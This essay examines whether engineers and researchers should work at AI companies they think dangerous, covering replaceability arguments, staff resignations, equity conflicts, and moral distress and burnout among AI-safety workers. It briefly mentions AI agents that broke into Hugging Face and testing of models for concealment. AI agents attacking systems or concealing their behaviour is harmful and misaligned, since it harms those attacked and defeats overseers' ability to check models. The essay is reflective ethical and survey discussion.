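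Pavel's work could also speed up other companies. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and rivals spend more when one company releases a strong model. The danger he adds may be greater than one would estimate from his employer's records. But if a rival would have had the same idea a month later, he has brought it forward by only a month.

Companies use the argument too. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to set up their own company, as Huamani (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Each company was meant to be more responsible than the others, which can't be true of them all, and each gave the others one more competitor to fear. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that companies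 keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

### Whether it ever excuses

The fourth premise would be doubtful even if the first three were sound. Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, because the man would have died anyway, yet both act wrongly. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Similarly, courts don't acquit a bank robber's getaway driver because the gang had another driver waiting.

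If Pavel could excuse his work by saying that someone else would do it, so could every engineer who might replace him. A thousand people could then build something dangerous, and each could give the same excuse.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), which begins with a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological weapons because someone else would do it anyway. Glover compared this with a remark in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture that a brave man can refuse to take part in a lie, so that even if the lie comes to rule the world, it does not do so through him. This is hard to defend as an absolute rule, because a scientist could follow it and keep out of weapons research while a rival took the job and made things worse for everybody else. Glover took results seriously, and he thought that people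 who say "it makes no difference" often forget the side effects. Refusing may encourage others to refuse, and agreeing may make the next bad job easier to accept.

Solzhenitsyn's principle is more attractive as a way of breaking ties. If the results would be the same whether Pavel stays or goes, then his staying does no good either. His only reasons to stay would be his salary and his enjoyment of the work, and he could get a fair amount of both elsewhere. (George, who is in poor health and has children to feed, has a much better claim on our sympathy.) The argument that someone else would do the job therefore shows at most that refusing is futile. A person has a positive reason to take the job if someone worse would otherwise do it, but he needs evidence for that.

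### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published unusually detailed reasons for taking such a job. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded a lot of research on AI risk, and was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude, and the written principles it should follow. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's whole future. He thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not yet allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence.

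He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. A leading company can study the newest models, publish evidence of frightening behaviour, set an example for its industry and argue for regulation with some authority. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that his work could be worthwhile even if the company did more harm than good, and that his background suits this job.

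He concedes a good deal to his critics:

- The worst danger may come from systems that disobey their written principles, in which case improving the principles won't help much.
- Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and he is adding to the concentration.
- An employee may speak less freely. He agreed with the company that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there.
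- Colleagues and money may change his opinions.
- His joining may lead outsiders to trust Anthropic more than they should.

His judgement that the world is better with Anthropic in it is the weakest part of the case. He admits that the comparison should include whatever the company's staff would have done instead, which nobody knows. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would cripple its business, which is when it would matter most.

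Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else may develop it anyway. This is still the replaceability argument, applied to companies rather than individuals. He considers the objection that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and should each act as they want all of them to act. He answers that some competitors seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't influence them. That may be true of some companies, but several have since said that they would slow down if the others did. He also warns against reasoning that "other people will build it, and I want to be part of the action."

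His argument for his own job is better than his argument for the company. He can name the task and say why he would do it better than the next candidate, and he says he hopes that if he turns out to be wrong, he will admit it and leave. Someone who trains models can't make the same argument unless their task is equally specific.

### One who stayed and two who left

Jacob Coxon did much the same work as Pavel. He spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, retelling a *Wall Street Journal* interview, says that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He resigned in September 2026 because he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that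 surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected trouble later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Coxon also rejected the argument that AI would be built anyway. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would be as responsible. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints Turkish translations of his posts, which call joining the race an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from inside a private company, and say that anyone who makes it ought to be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. He thought an agreement between American companies was a better course, and that the attack on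 Hugging Face had made it more feasible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his question to other researchers: "Should you put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'"? He wanted them to call for different conditions.

Anthropic could presumably replace someone who had been there for four months, so losing his labour can't have slowed it much. Almost everything his resignation achieved came from the side effects Glover described. An engineer who quietly left to work at a bank would probably achieve much less.

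Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 for different reasons. He led its safeguards research team, so he was already working to reduce the danger. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reports that his letter warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and he meant his own actions as well as the company's. He published his reasons in *Why I Left Anthropic*, under the name mrinank. He wanted to explore the questions that felt essential to him, perhaps take a degree in poetry, and practise "courageous speech".

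The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* presents the letter as a hint that the company had drifted from its founding principles, and connects it with money from authoritarian governments and work for the American military. Sharma did write about pressures inside the organisation, but he was at least as concerned with how he wanted to live. He resembles George more than Coxon does. If his successor was less able, Sharma's leaving may have made the world slightly less safe, but Williams would not have thought this settled whether he should go.

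Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he wrote that the company was "trying its best" but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* attributes his decision to the fear that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. That is the reporter's explanation, and Hubinger may have had other reasons.

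Hubinger's admission supports both sides. If Anthropic has no plan, somebody ought to be doing his job, but the lack of a plan is also a very good reason for Anthropic not to build superintelligence.

### What money does to judgement

Employees of AI companies are judging whether their work is wrong while earning a lot from it. In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a value that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. At $2 trillion, a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million.

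One Anthropic employee with shares has said that he argues for commercially costly measures without thinking about how they would affect his wealth. He may be right, but people are poor at noticing how self-interest affects their judgment. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the file from a real lawsuit and randomly assigned each person to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side. The plaintiffs predicted a much larger award from the judge than the defendants did, although everyone had read the same evidence and could earn money by guessing accurately. The gap was much smaller among people who learned their side only after reading the file.

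This is a good reason to work out one's views before taking the job. Carlsmith had published his opinions about AI risk years before he joined, so he and everyone else can compare his later opinions with them. He also said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably afford to leave. When a reader objected to his taking shares at all, he replied that he would accept them for now, partly for what he could give away and partly for his and his family's security, and might give them up later.

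Promising the money to charity doesn't remove the problem. According to another employee, Anthropic matches the shares that some early staff pledge to charity three to one. If the match is also in shares, charities lose four dollars for every dollar a pledged share falls, so an employee who wants to give the money away could care more about the share price than one who wants to keep it.

Coxon's case is less complicated by financial interest, though not free of it. He gave up Anthropic shares two months before they would have become his. Axios notes that he still has shares in OpenAI, but his warning was also aimed at OpenAI, so it ran against that interest.

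Money may not be the strongest influence. The employee who dismissed the effect of his shares readily admitted that other things influenced him, such as his friends at work, the status of the job and the pleasure of being an insider. Giving up shares would not remove those influences. Companies face pressure as well. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about a week after Sharma left, Dario Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial demands.

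### Safety work and capability work

Pavel and Coxon did capability work, which makes AI able to do more, while Hubinger and Sharma did safety work, which is supposed to make it less dangerous. If someone just as good would replace Pavel or Hubinger, then Pavel adds less danger than he might think, and Hubinger prevents less.

The line between safety research and work that makes AI more capable is blurry. Paul Christiano and others developed a way to train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which they meant as safety research. The method later helped turn an awkward text generator into ChatGPT.

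Safety staff can also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Nate Soares made this point to a Google DeepMind researcher in the discussion under his essay "A case for courage", which urged people to say plainly how dangerous they think AI is. The researcher had explained that staff who want permission to give interviews have to be careful about voicing their more alarming beliefs. Soares answered that an alignment researcher who can keep a job only by never publicly calling the AI race insane would do better to resign and give that as the reason. He thought a mass resignation by alignment researchers would shock governments into paying attention.

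The DeepMind researcher doubted it, because companies could tell politicians that the people who stop chatbots from flattering their users are doing alignment, and most of those people wouldn't quit. He also argued that a press office's rules reveal little about the managers who decide on safety, whom he could influence from inside. Both may be right, since a mass resignation might well fail, and a researcher who has to stay silent still lends the company some credibility. Hubinger's post suggests that Anthropic, at least, doesn't require this particular silence. Anyone thinking of joining a safety team could ask before signing what its members may say in public and when they last stopped or delayed a release.

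### Whether outsiders should blame them

In a comment on the same essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people who fear AI should call those who build it evil and shun them until they quit. He thought that people who call an industry a threat to all children but stay friendly with its staff will not seem serious.

An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities disagreed. He took the job because he thinks it lowers the risk on balance, although he sees about a one in four chance that it is a horrible mistake. He argued that working at an AI company requires less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even though it could do far more harm, because most AI staff don't believe they are doing harm. Miller replied that AI staff have all heard the arguments. Another participant said that someone who works hard for a business without knowing it is a fraud still has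 some duty to help clean up. The employee then conceded that it is fair to accuse many AI staff of negligence or wilful ignorance.

People who help build what they fear are better accused of negligence than of evil. Others in the discussion wanted to condemn the work but not the people doing it, because calling someone evil makes it harder for him to change his mind and is difficult to take back if it was wrong. Outsiders usually know what a company does but not why a given person works there. Shunning may also drive away the wrong people, since an engineer who is already uneasy will feel it far more than one who thinks the subject is silly. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that a comparison with Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the Nazi death camps, made him less willing to talk to the critics.

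Some people who discuss AI risk online argue that staff have a duty to investigate their employer. In their view, someone who gives most of their working energy to a company whose product could be catastrophic should find out what it is doing, including whether it lobbies against regulation, and object if the answer is bad. They would not have to rule out every remote chance of harm. A critic replied that it is sensible to take some risks with one's judgement, as he had when he accepted a secret research job at 23, and that pressure from staff is not always wise. His reply shows that the duty has limits, but it hardly shows that a well-paid engineer is excused from spending a few evenings reading and asking the policy team some awkward questions.

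Blame should then depend on what a person found out, or avoided finding out. A colleague of Pavel's who has studied the arguments and sincerely rejects them isn't knowingly risking anyone's life. Someone who avoids the subject because she suspects she wouldn't like the answer is easier to blame. Pavel accepts the 10%, so he can't plead ignorance, and whether he deserves blame depends on how good his reasons are for staying.

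The angriest criticism in September fell on Hubinger, who had spoken openly. Newport treats Hubinger's estimate as a threat in the title of *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger was giving a warning, and if people punish warnings, the next employee with a frightening estimate will keep it private. The anger is still understandable, because Hubinger's employer is building the thing he warned about.

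### Pavel's decision

Pavel is complicit in the danger by any of these accounts. He takes part willingly, he knows the risk, and his job is central to making the models work, though he has no wish to hurt anybody. His contribution is smaller because someone else could do his job, but it still counts. His job description gives him little say over safety, so he can't claim to be keeping out a more reckless rival unless he can point to decisions he would make differently.

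Pavel might still believe that his company has to stay ahead because the others are worse. That belief relies on the argument about companies, and he should find out how much of it he still believes after a long conversation with someone who has left. Coxon would tell him that even a company with good intentions has no right to make this bet for everyone. Pavel would also need an answer to that, since nobody outside the company agreed to the 10%.

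As things stand, his reasons for staying in his current job are poor. If he moved to the team that tests models for concealment, capability work would lose part of an engineer's output, and the testing team would gain whatever he can do that the next candidate couldn't. If that team has no place for him, or no power to delay anything, he can afford to look for work elsewhere. He earns $400,000 a year, so he can't say, as George could, that his children depend on this particular job.

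If he decides to stay for a while, he should write down what would make him leave, such as the company overruling the safety team about the result on the dashboard. He should do this before his next shares arrive, and give a copy to a friend who owns no shares in the company.

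## Guilt, helplessness and burnout

Pavel could write that list, give his friend a copy and still lie awake at three in the morning. He would probably call the feeling guilt, but it might be fear, exhaustion or anger at his employer. If he has neglected a duty, he should start doing it, but if he is exhausted, taking on more work will make that worse.

### Seven states and the beliefs in them

Most emotions include a belief that can be false. Bennett (2025), in *Moral Distress, Disempowerment, and Responsibility*, gives the example of someone frightened of a snake by his foot until a friend points out that it is an inanimate object. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it suits the facts. People who fear an AI catastrophe can easily confuse the seven states below.

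| State | The belief it contains | When the belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Something I care about is in danger | The danger is real, even if it is unlikely |
| Guilt | I did wrong, or failed to do what I ought | I had a duty, could have met it and have no excuse |
| Shame | I am a bad or inadequate person | The fault is a lasting part of my character |
| Agent-regret | I caused this harm, though I wasn't at fault | The harm has happened and my action helped cause it |
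| Moral distress | Something is stopping me from doing what I ought to do | The obstacle is real and the action would be right |
| Moral injury | I took part in a grave wrong, or people I trusted betrayed me | The wrong or the betrayal really happened |
| Burnout | I have nothing left to give, and my work achieves little | Long strain at work has worn me out (my work may still be useful) |

Fear is the easiest of these feelings to justify. Anyone who accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe has reason to be afraid, although that doesn't show how much fear is useful.

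Guilt is warranted only when someone has neglected a duty. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviews people for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says it seems to her simply true that people who aren't doing more should feel guilty, but this is true only of those who owe more than they are doing. If Joyce has done her fair share and stays at home on Tuesday, she would be mistaken to feel guilty about it. Pavel has better grounds for guilt, because his work puts other people at risk now.

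In 1971 the psychologist Helen Block Lewis distinguished guilt about what a person has done from shame about who the person is. Someone who misses a meeting she had promised to attend might feel guilty about missing it, and ashamed if she concludes that she is selfish, although one missed meeting is poor evidence of selfishness.

Agent-regret is Bernard Williams's term for regret at having caused harm without being at fault. In his example, a lorry driver blamelessly runs over a child, and his regret differs from a spectator's because he was driving. Nobody can fittingly feel this about an AI catastrophe yet, because none has happened. But an engineer who had taken every reasonable care in training the agents that broke into Hugging Face could feel it about the break-in.

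The term "moral injury" comes from work with soldiers. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans, used it for what happens to people when someone in authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues extended it to the lasting harm of doing, failing to prevent or witnessing things that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. The term would apply to a safety researcher whose managers suppressed her results and released a model that then killed people, but it is too strong for unease about where the industry is heading.

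The World Health Organization defines burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress, marked by exhaustion, growing distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and a feeling of being ineffective. By that definition, Joyce can burn out from working on her ward but not from reading about AI at home. Burnout also doesn't show whether a person has done enough, since people can wear themselves out whether or not they have met their duties.

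### Moral distress on a hospital ward

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the idea of moral distress in a 1984 book on nursing ethics. He was describing nurses who know what they ought to do but find that "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible to pursue the right course of action". Bennett imagines a nurse whose hospital tells her to give every new patient expensive, unnecessary blood tests. She objects but has no authority to stop it. In a 2001 study that Bennett cites, 69% of nurses said they had to compromise their values because of hospital policy, doctors' requests or administrative rules. Many nurses who suffer from moral distress leave the profession, and other studies link it to burnout.

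Later writers struggled to say how moral distress differs from other bad feelings. If it is defined as a negative feeling about an obstacle, it could be anger, and if it is defined as a set of stress symptoms, we could call it stress. Some writers added that the nurse must be involved in the situation, but the patient is involved too. Moti Gorin proposed that the nurse must also feel responsible for it.

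Bennett answers that this makes moral distress impossible to tell apart from guilt. He thinks these writers lost sight of Jameton's original point, that something prevents the nurse from acting. He calls this disempowerment, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Moral distress is a response to being unable to do what someone in one's job ought to do.
2. People are not responsible for a result that they had no power to avoid.
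3. So if moral distress included the belief "I am responsible", it would always rest on a mistake.
4. But moral distress is sometimes fitting.
5. So a good theory has to allow that it can fit someone who lacks the power to act, and a theory built on that belief can't.

Lisa Tessman has defended the view that Bennett attacks. She argues that it can be fitting for a nurse to feel responsible when she has done something that ought to be unthinkable for her, even if she couldn't have avoided it. Bennett replies that the health workers in the cases he surveys haven't clearly done anything wrong.

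A more serious difficulty is that many obstacles are only partial. The nurse with the blood tests could refuse to do them and risk her job. Bennett accepts that people with moral distress don't always think they are completely powerless. But in that case some of them may also be partly responsible, and a little guilt alongside the distress would be fitting. His argument is strongest when the person has no choice left, as with a nurse who tried to stop a resuscitation she believed the patient didn't want and was physically removed.

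### Whether it fits people who fear AI

Suppose Pavel's managers decide to continue the training run despite the result on the dashboard, and forbid him to discuss it. This would be a clear case of moral distress. Bennett says health workers very often complain that they can't raise questions with colleagues, and Pavel would have the same complaint.

But Pavel's general unease about training powerful models is better described as guilt than as moral distress, because nobody is stopping him from resigning. Bennett similarly thinks guilt is the better word for health workers' remorse at having taken a job that prevents them from acting well, if they were free to choose it. If Pavel called his guilt moral distress, he could blame an institution for a choice that is still his.

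Hanna is harder to classify. She can't do her job well if a company refuses her the data she needs to test its model, but the company may say it never owed an outsider access. She is also unsure whether her research will make the world safer or help companies release dangerous systems. Bennett does count some uncertainty as disempowering. In one of his cases, a hospital assigned a physician a brain-dead pregnant patient for organ donation without saying whether anyone had considered continuing the pregnancy. The physician asked for an ethics consultation, and the hospital's refusal left the physician unsure. Most of Hanna's uncertainty has a different cause. Nobody knows whether her method will do more good than harm, because the subject is difficult.

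Bennett's account seems to exclude Joyce. He says a health worker whose conscience tells her to devote herself to stopping climate change, but whose job leaves her no time, wouldn't count as morally distressed, because the term is generally reserved for obstacles at work. Joyce also isn't sure what she should do, and nobody is preventing her from doing it. Not every inability is a form of disempowerment in Bennett's sense, either. For example, a nurse's inability to run faster than sound has nothing to do with moral distress. Joyce's inability to slow a global industry by herself seems closer to this than to the nurse's inability to stop the blood tests.

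Her distress may still resemble another of Bennett's cases. A student nurse heard a severely disabled patient tell a physician that they no longer wished to live. The physician sent the student to fetch 30 milligrams of morphine and then to attend to someone else, and when the student came back the patient was dead. In an account given decades later, the student was distressed at having had no part in the decision and no chance to discuss it afterwards, but never objected that the death was wrong. Joyce could fairly say that a few companies are making a decision about her children's lives without asking her. If citizens ought to have a say in such decisions, she is being denied a say that her role as a citizen entitles her to.

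This extends Bennett's idea from jobs to citizenship, which he doesn't do himself. It would make Joyce's distress fitting without making her responsible for the danger. A vote or a public inquiry might relieve this kind of distress, but telling her that she personally isn't to blame probably wouldn't, since she never thought she was.

Helplessness is broader than moral distress. It includes the belief that "Nothing I do will make any difference". This is close to true if Joyce means that she can't prevent a catastrophe alone, but false if she means that she can't persuade a colleague to come to a meeting.

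### Sick leave at the AI Security Institute

The best-known evidence that fear of AI is affecting people's health is a *Financial Times* article of 22 September 2026, "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society". According to SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, the newspaper's sources said several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, were on sick leave with stress and getting counselling. The sources attributed low morale and burnout to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about how fast AI was improving and spreading.

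SBS says staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported similar troubles. A DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible job and that many people were resigning or taking sick leave for their mental health. A former researcher at the institute said that specialists in computer security and biochemistry were especially alarmed by what recent models could do. Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI this year and went home to Vietnam, has written publicly about the damage to his mental health.

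"Several" is a vague number. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the institute's staff at roughly 100, so five people on leave would be about 5%. Whether that is alarming or fairly ordinary depends on the rate of stress leave in similar government offices. The newspaper's sources were also willing to talk to a reporter about stress, and their contented colleagues had less reason to get in touch.

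Jacob Coxon said on the BBC that month that people still at Anthropic are frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). His claim is evidence of fear, which can be a reasonable response to the facts and doesn't necessarily make people ill.

### Deadlines, managers and the danger itself

In its headline, the *Financial Times* blames fears of a threat to society, but its sources also blamed ordinary working conditions. According to Babel's report on the article, four of them mentioned the tight testing deadlines. If deadlines are the main cause, the institute could fix much of the problem by doubling the time for each test, but that would only prolong the staff's fear if the main cause is what the tests reveal.

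The two causes can also make each other worse. Having only two weeks to test software is unpleasant even when the software just runs payroll, and it is much worse when the tester believes that missing something could help somebody make a virus. Her distress could reasonably be called moral distress, because the schedule prevents her from doing the job as she thinks it should be done.

Management is a third possible cause. In Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* (2026), a former employee of the institute says that people who believe they are working on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic workplace. This is plausible, because a manager who thinks humanity's survival depends on a report can easily justify asking people to work all weekend. The manager's belief would then harm staff, including those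 who don't share it.

Some of the fear had little to do with catastrophe. The DeepMind employee referred to a dispute at Google in April over using its AI in classified American military work. Someone can be deeply upset about helping an army without thinking AI will escape human control.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of people who deal with bias in AI systems, found what several of them called ethical fatigue, the strain of keeping up a moral commitment in an organisation that undervalues it or only pretends to share it. Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain when they had to speak for inclusion in otherwise uniform teams. The participants worried about unfair software rather than extinction, but their complaint is close to what Jameton described. This suggests that an employer could cause much of the same distress in safety staff by ignoring them, even if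 the danger were far smaller.

The size of the danger might also demoralise people who work to reduce it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses can become demoralised because the work never ends and one person's effect can feel small beside the possible harm. It compares them to therapists who wonder what their work is for when so many people are in distress. This resembles pseudoinefficacy, but it is an argument by analogy, without measurements of how many testers feel this way.

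### Surveys of people who work on the danger

In June 2026 Rodriguez recorded a podcast with Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org. Greenberg's team had surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

According to 80,000 Hours, 68% of respondents had difficulty switching off from work, 60% had imposter syndrome (the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job), 59% had experienced some burnout, 56% felt guilt and 54% felt anxiety or worry. The median respondent picked six difficulties from a list. Of the respondents, 52% said their difficulties at least moderately hurt their productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major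 depression.

These are high figures, but they are less precise than they look. With 80 respondents, chance alone gives the 56% for guilt a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. People who find their work upsetting are also more likely to fill in a survey about it. If those who feel guilty were twice as likely to respond as those who don't, the true share $x$ would satisfy

$$\frac{2x}{2x + (1 - x)} = 0.56,$$

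which gives about 39%. The published figures also combine people who fear AI with people who are upset about factory farms. Greenberg himself says that "burnout" can mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages. Only 22% picked fear of death, a third as many as had trouble switching off. If dread of extinction caused most of the trouble, it would probably rank higher. Imposter syndrome and working long evenings are common in many competitive careers. In a 2020 survey by the journal *Nature* of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% said they had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. The questions differed, so this doesn't show that scientists are worse off than people who work on AI risk, but it does make 45% look less exceptional.

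Insecure jobs probably matter too. In a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to, two thirds sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected, and the shortage of well-paid local jobs was the worst obstacle they reported. If Hanna sleeps badly in the month before her grant ends, it may have little to do with the danger from AI.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a forum post, reports a fair amount of burnout in the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organisations. This is one visitor's impression and can't show how common burnout is, but it comes from a place where most people work on AI.

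### Anxiety outside the field

Much of the research on "AI anxiety" is about losing a job. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, describes a study that links workers' belief that AI could replace them with emotional exhaustion, which is one part of burnout. Another study in the review links having to use AI tools with job stress, though the link is weaker among people who feel confident using them. A survey that asks only whether AI makes people anxious can't be used to distinguish those who worry about the software that plans their shifts from those who fear a catastrophe.

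The figures in the news may not measure distress about an AI catastrophe. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI, according to Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) says that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. Concern can be a mild opinion about policy, and two of the young people CBS interviewed mentioned privacy and reliance on AI.

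When a psychotherapist running a workshop in Oregon asked the psychologists there whether their clients raised existential fears about AI, about half said yes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* (2026). A therapist could say yes because of one client, so this doesn't mean that half of all clients have these fears. The newspaper also describes a mother of three in New Hampshire with obsessive-compulsive disorder who thought about AI almost constantly for days after reading predictions of doom and learning that people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. She says her mind tricks her into believing that thinking about a danger will keep her safe.

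A 2024 study by Alkhalifah and colleagues asked 300 participants directly about existential anxiety. Of these, 96% reported a fear of death connected with AI and 88% reported guilt over possible AI catastrophes. Many were probably agreeing that such things are worrying when the questionnaire suggested them. Otherwise, guilt about AI would be more common among ordinary people than guilt about anything to do with work is among the professionals in Greenberg's survey, which is hard to believe.

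### The comparison with climate distress

The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares AI anxiety to depression over climate change. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, she says people sense that something is deeply wrong but feel that acting would be "futile". Climate distress is a useful comparison because researchers have studied it for longer and in far larger samples.

Caroline Hickman and colleagues published the best-known study in 2021, a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84% were at least moderately worried. More than half said it made them feel guilty, and more than half said it made them feel powerless. Over 45% said their feelings harmed their daily lives. Distress was also greater among those who thought their government was failing to respond and felt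 betrayed by it. This sense of betrayal is close to what Shay meant by moral injury.

Later work found similar levels of worry. In 2024 Lewandowski and colleagues reported that 85% of 15,793 Americans in the same age group were at least moderately worried about climate change, and 38% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. But researchers get much lower figures when they ask about symptoms such as nightmares or trouble concentrating. Whitmarsh and colleagues found in 2022 that most British adults were concerned about climate change but only about 5% had climate anxiety on such a measure. The share of people who say they are worried about AI could likewise be many times higher than the share who say the worry keeps them awake.

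Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) studied more than 12,000 people, mostly students, in 32 countries. In 31 of those countries, people with stronger negative emotions about climate change had worse mental wellbeing. This doesn't show that climate change made them unwell, because people who are already anxious may worry more about everything, including the climate.

The comparison is weakest for guilt. Nearly everyone in a rich country adds to climate change by driving, flying or heating a home, so some guilt about it may be fitting. Joyce adds almost nothing to the danger from AI. If she feels as guilty as the young people in Hickman's survey, her guilt must be about what she hasn't done. Pavel is more like an oil company employee, and Hickman's survey of 16- to 25-year-olds wasn't designed to study such people.

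Powerlessness over AI also differs from powerlessness over the climate. A person who is worried about the climate can insulate a house or stop flying and see the result on a bill, even if the effect on the climate is negligible. There is no obvious household equivalent for AI. Climate change is also already visible in floods and heatwaves, and scientists agree on its cause. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may have friends who think the idea is silly, which could make her lonelier but also gives her a reason to hope that she is wrong.

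### What nobody has measured

None of these surveys shows how common moral distress is among people who fear an AI catastrophe, or whether someone who puts the risk at 50% is more distressed than someone who puts it at 5%. They also miss people who left the field because they couldn't bear it, and people like Joyce, who fears a catastrophe but doesn't work on AI and isn't in therapy. Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026) is open to any adult who engages with effective altruism, and its organisers promise results this year. It may give better figures for that community, but its respondents will still be self-selected.

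Even a large survey of AI staff could mislead if it left out working hours. Suppose that 60% of people who work long hours burn out and 30% of everyone else does, whether or not they fear AI. If 80% of the frightened staff and 40% of the unworried staff work long hours, burnout will be

$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 54\%$$

among the frightened and 42% among the unworried. Fear would seem to add 12 percentage points, although two people with the same hours would run the same risk. But if the frightened staff work late because they are frightened, fear is still part of the reason they burn out. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or two, starting before they were exhausted.

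## Ways of living with the burden

People who are already exhausted can't wait two years for such a study, and some have written about what helped them. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects dozens of these essays and warns that an approach that suits one reader may be bad for another. Advice needs to be checked for both truth and usefulness, because it can be true without helping anyone, or calm people despite being false.

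### "Not my fault"

In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, Elmore admits that she often feels as if saving the world were her job. She then gets angry with herself for failing to persuade people to stop building superintelligence, as though she ought to be able to. This feels to her like compassion and duty, but she calls it a "delusion of omnipotence". She thinks it is tempting because it lets her believe she could win if she only tried harder, but it also makes her count every day without victory as her failure. When she remembers that the threat is not her fault, she usually cries, because it means that everyone could die even if she does her best. A few minutes later she feels calmer and goes back to work, because she wants to protect people.

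Elmore is right in her two main claims, that she didn't create the danger and that she can't end it alone. Both are also true of Joyce. But neither determines how much a person is obliged to do. The hiker with the water bottle didn't start the forest fire either, and she still had to pour her water on it. Elmore doesn't use her essay as a reason to stop, since she runs a campaign for a living. She rejects only the idea that she must guarantee the result, and nobody has that duty.

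The only evidence that this helps is Elmore's own experience, and she says she often forgets it. It would probably help someone who feels guilty more than someone who is afraid. A frightened person may well feel worse after learning that the outcome is beyond their control, and Elmore finds the helplessness excruciating before it passes.

### Panic and long campaigns

Elmore also thinks people who fear AI confuse panic with seriousness. Some tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, after which they will have either won or died. She has seen people so burnt out that dying starts to look like a relief. She thinks they refuse to live normally because refusing feels like fighting the danger, and because they are afraid they would stop working if they relaxed.

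A reader asked Elmore whether her preference for plans of several years meant giving up on cases where catastrophe comes sooner. Elmore asked whether the people panicking about that possibility were doing any useful work on it. That is a fair question, but people can also make short plans calmly. The choice depends on how much each plan would achieve and how likely it is that there will be time for it. If a five-year campaign would achieve three times as much as a one-year campaign, it is the better choice as long as the chance of having five years is above one in three.

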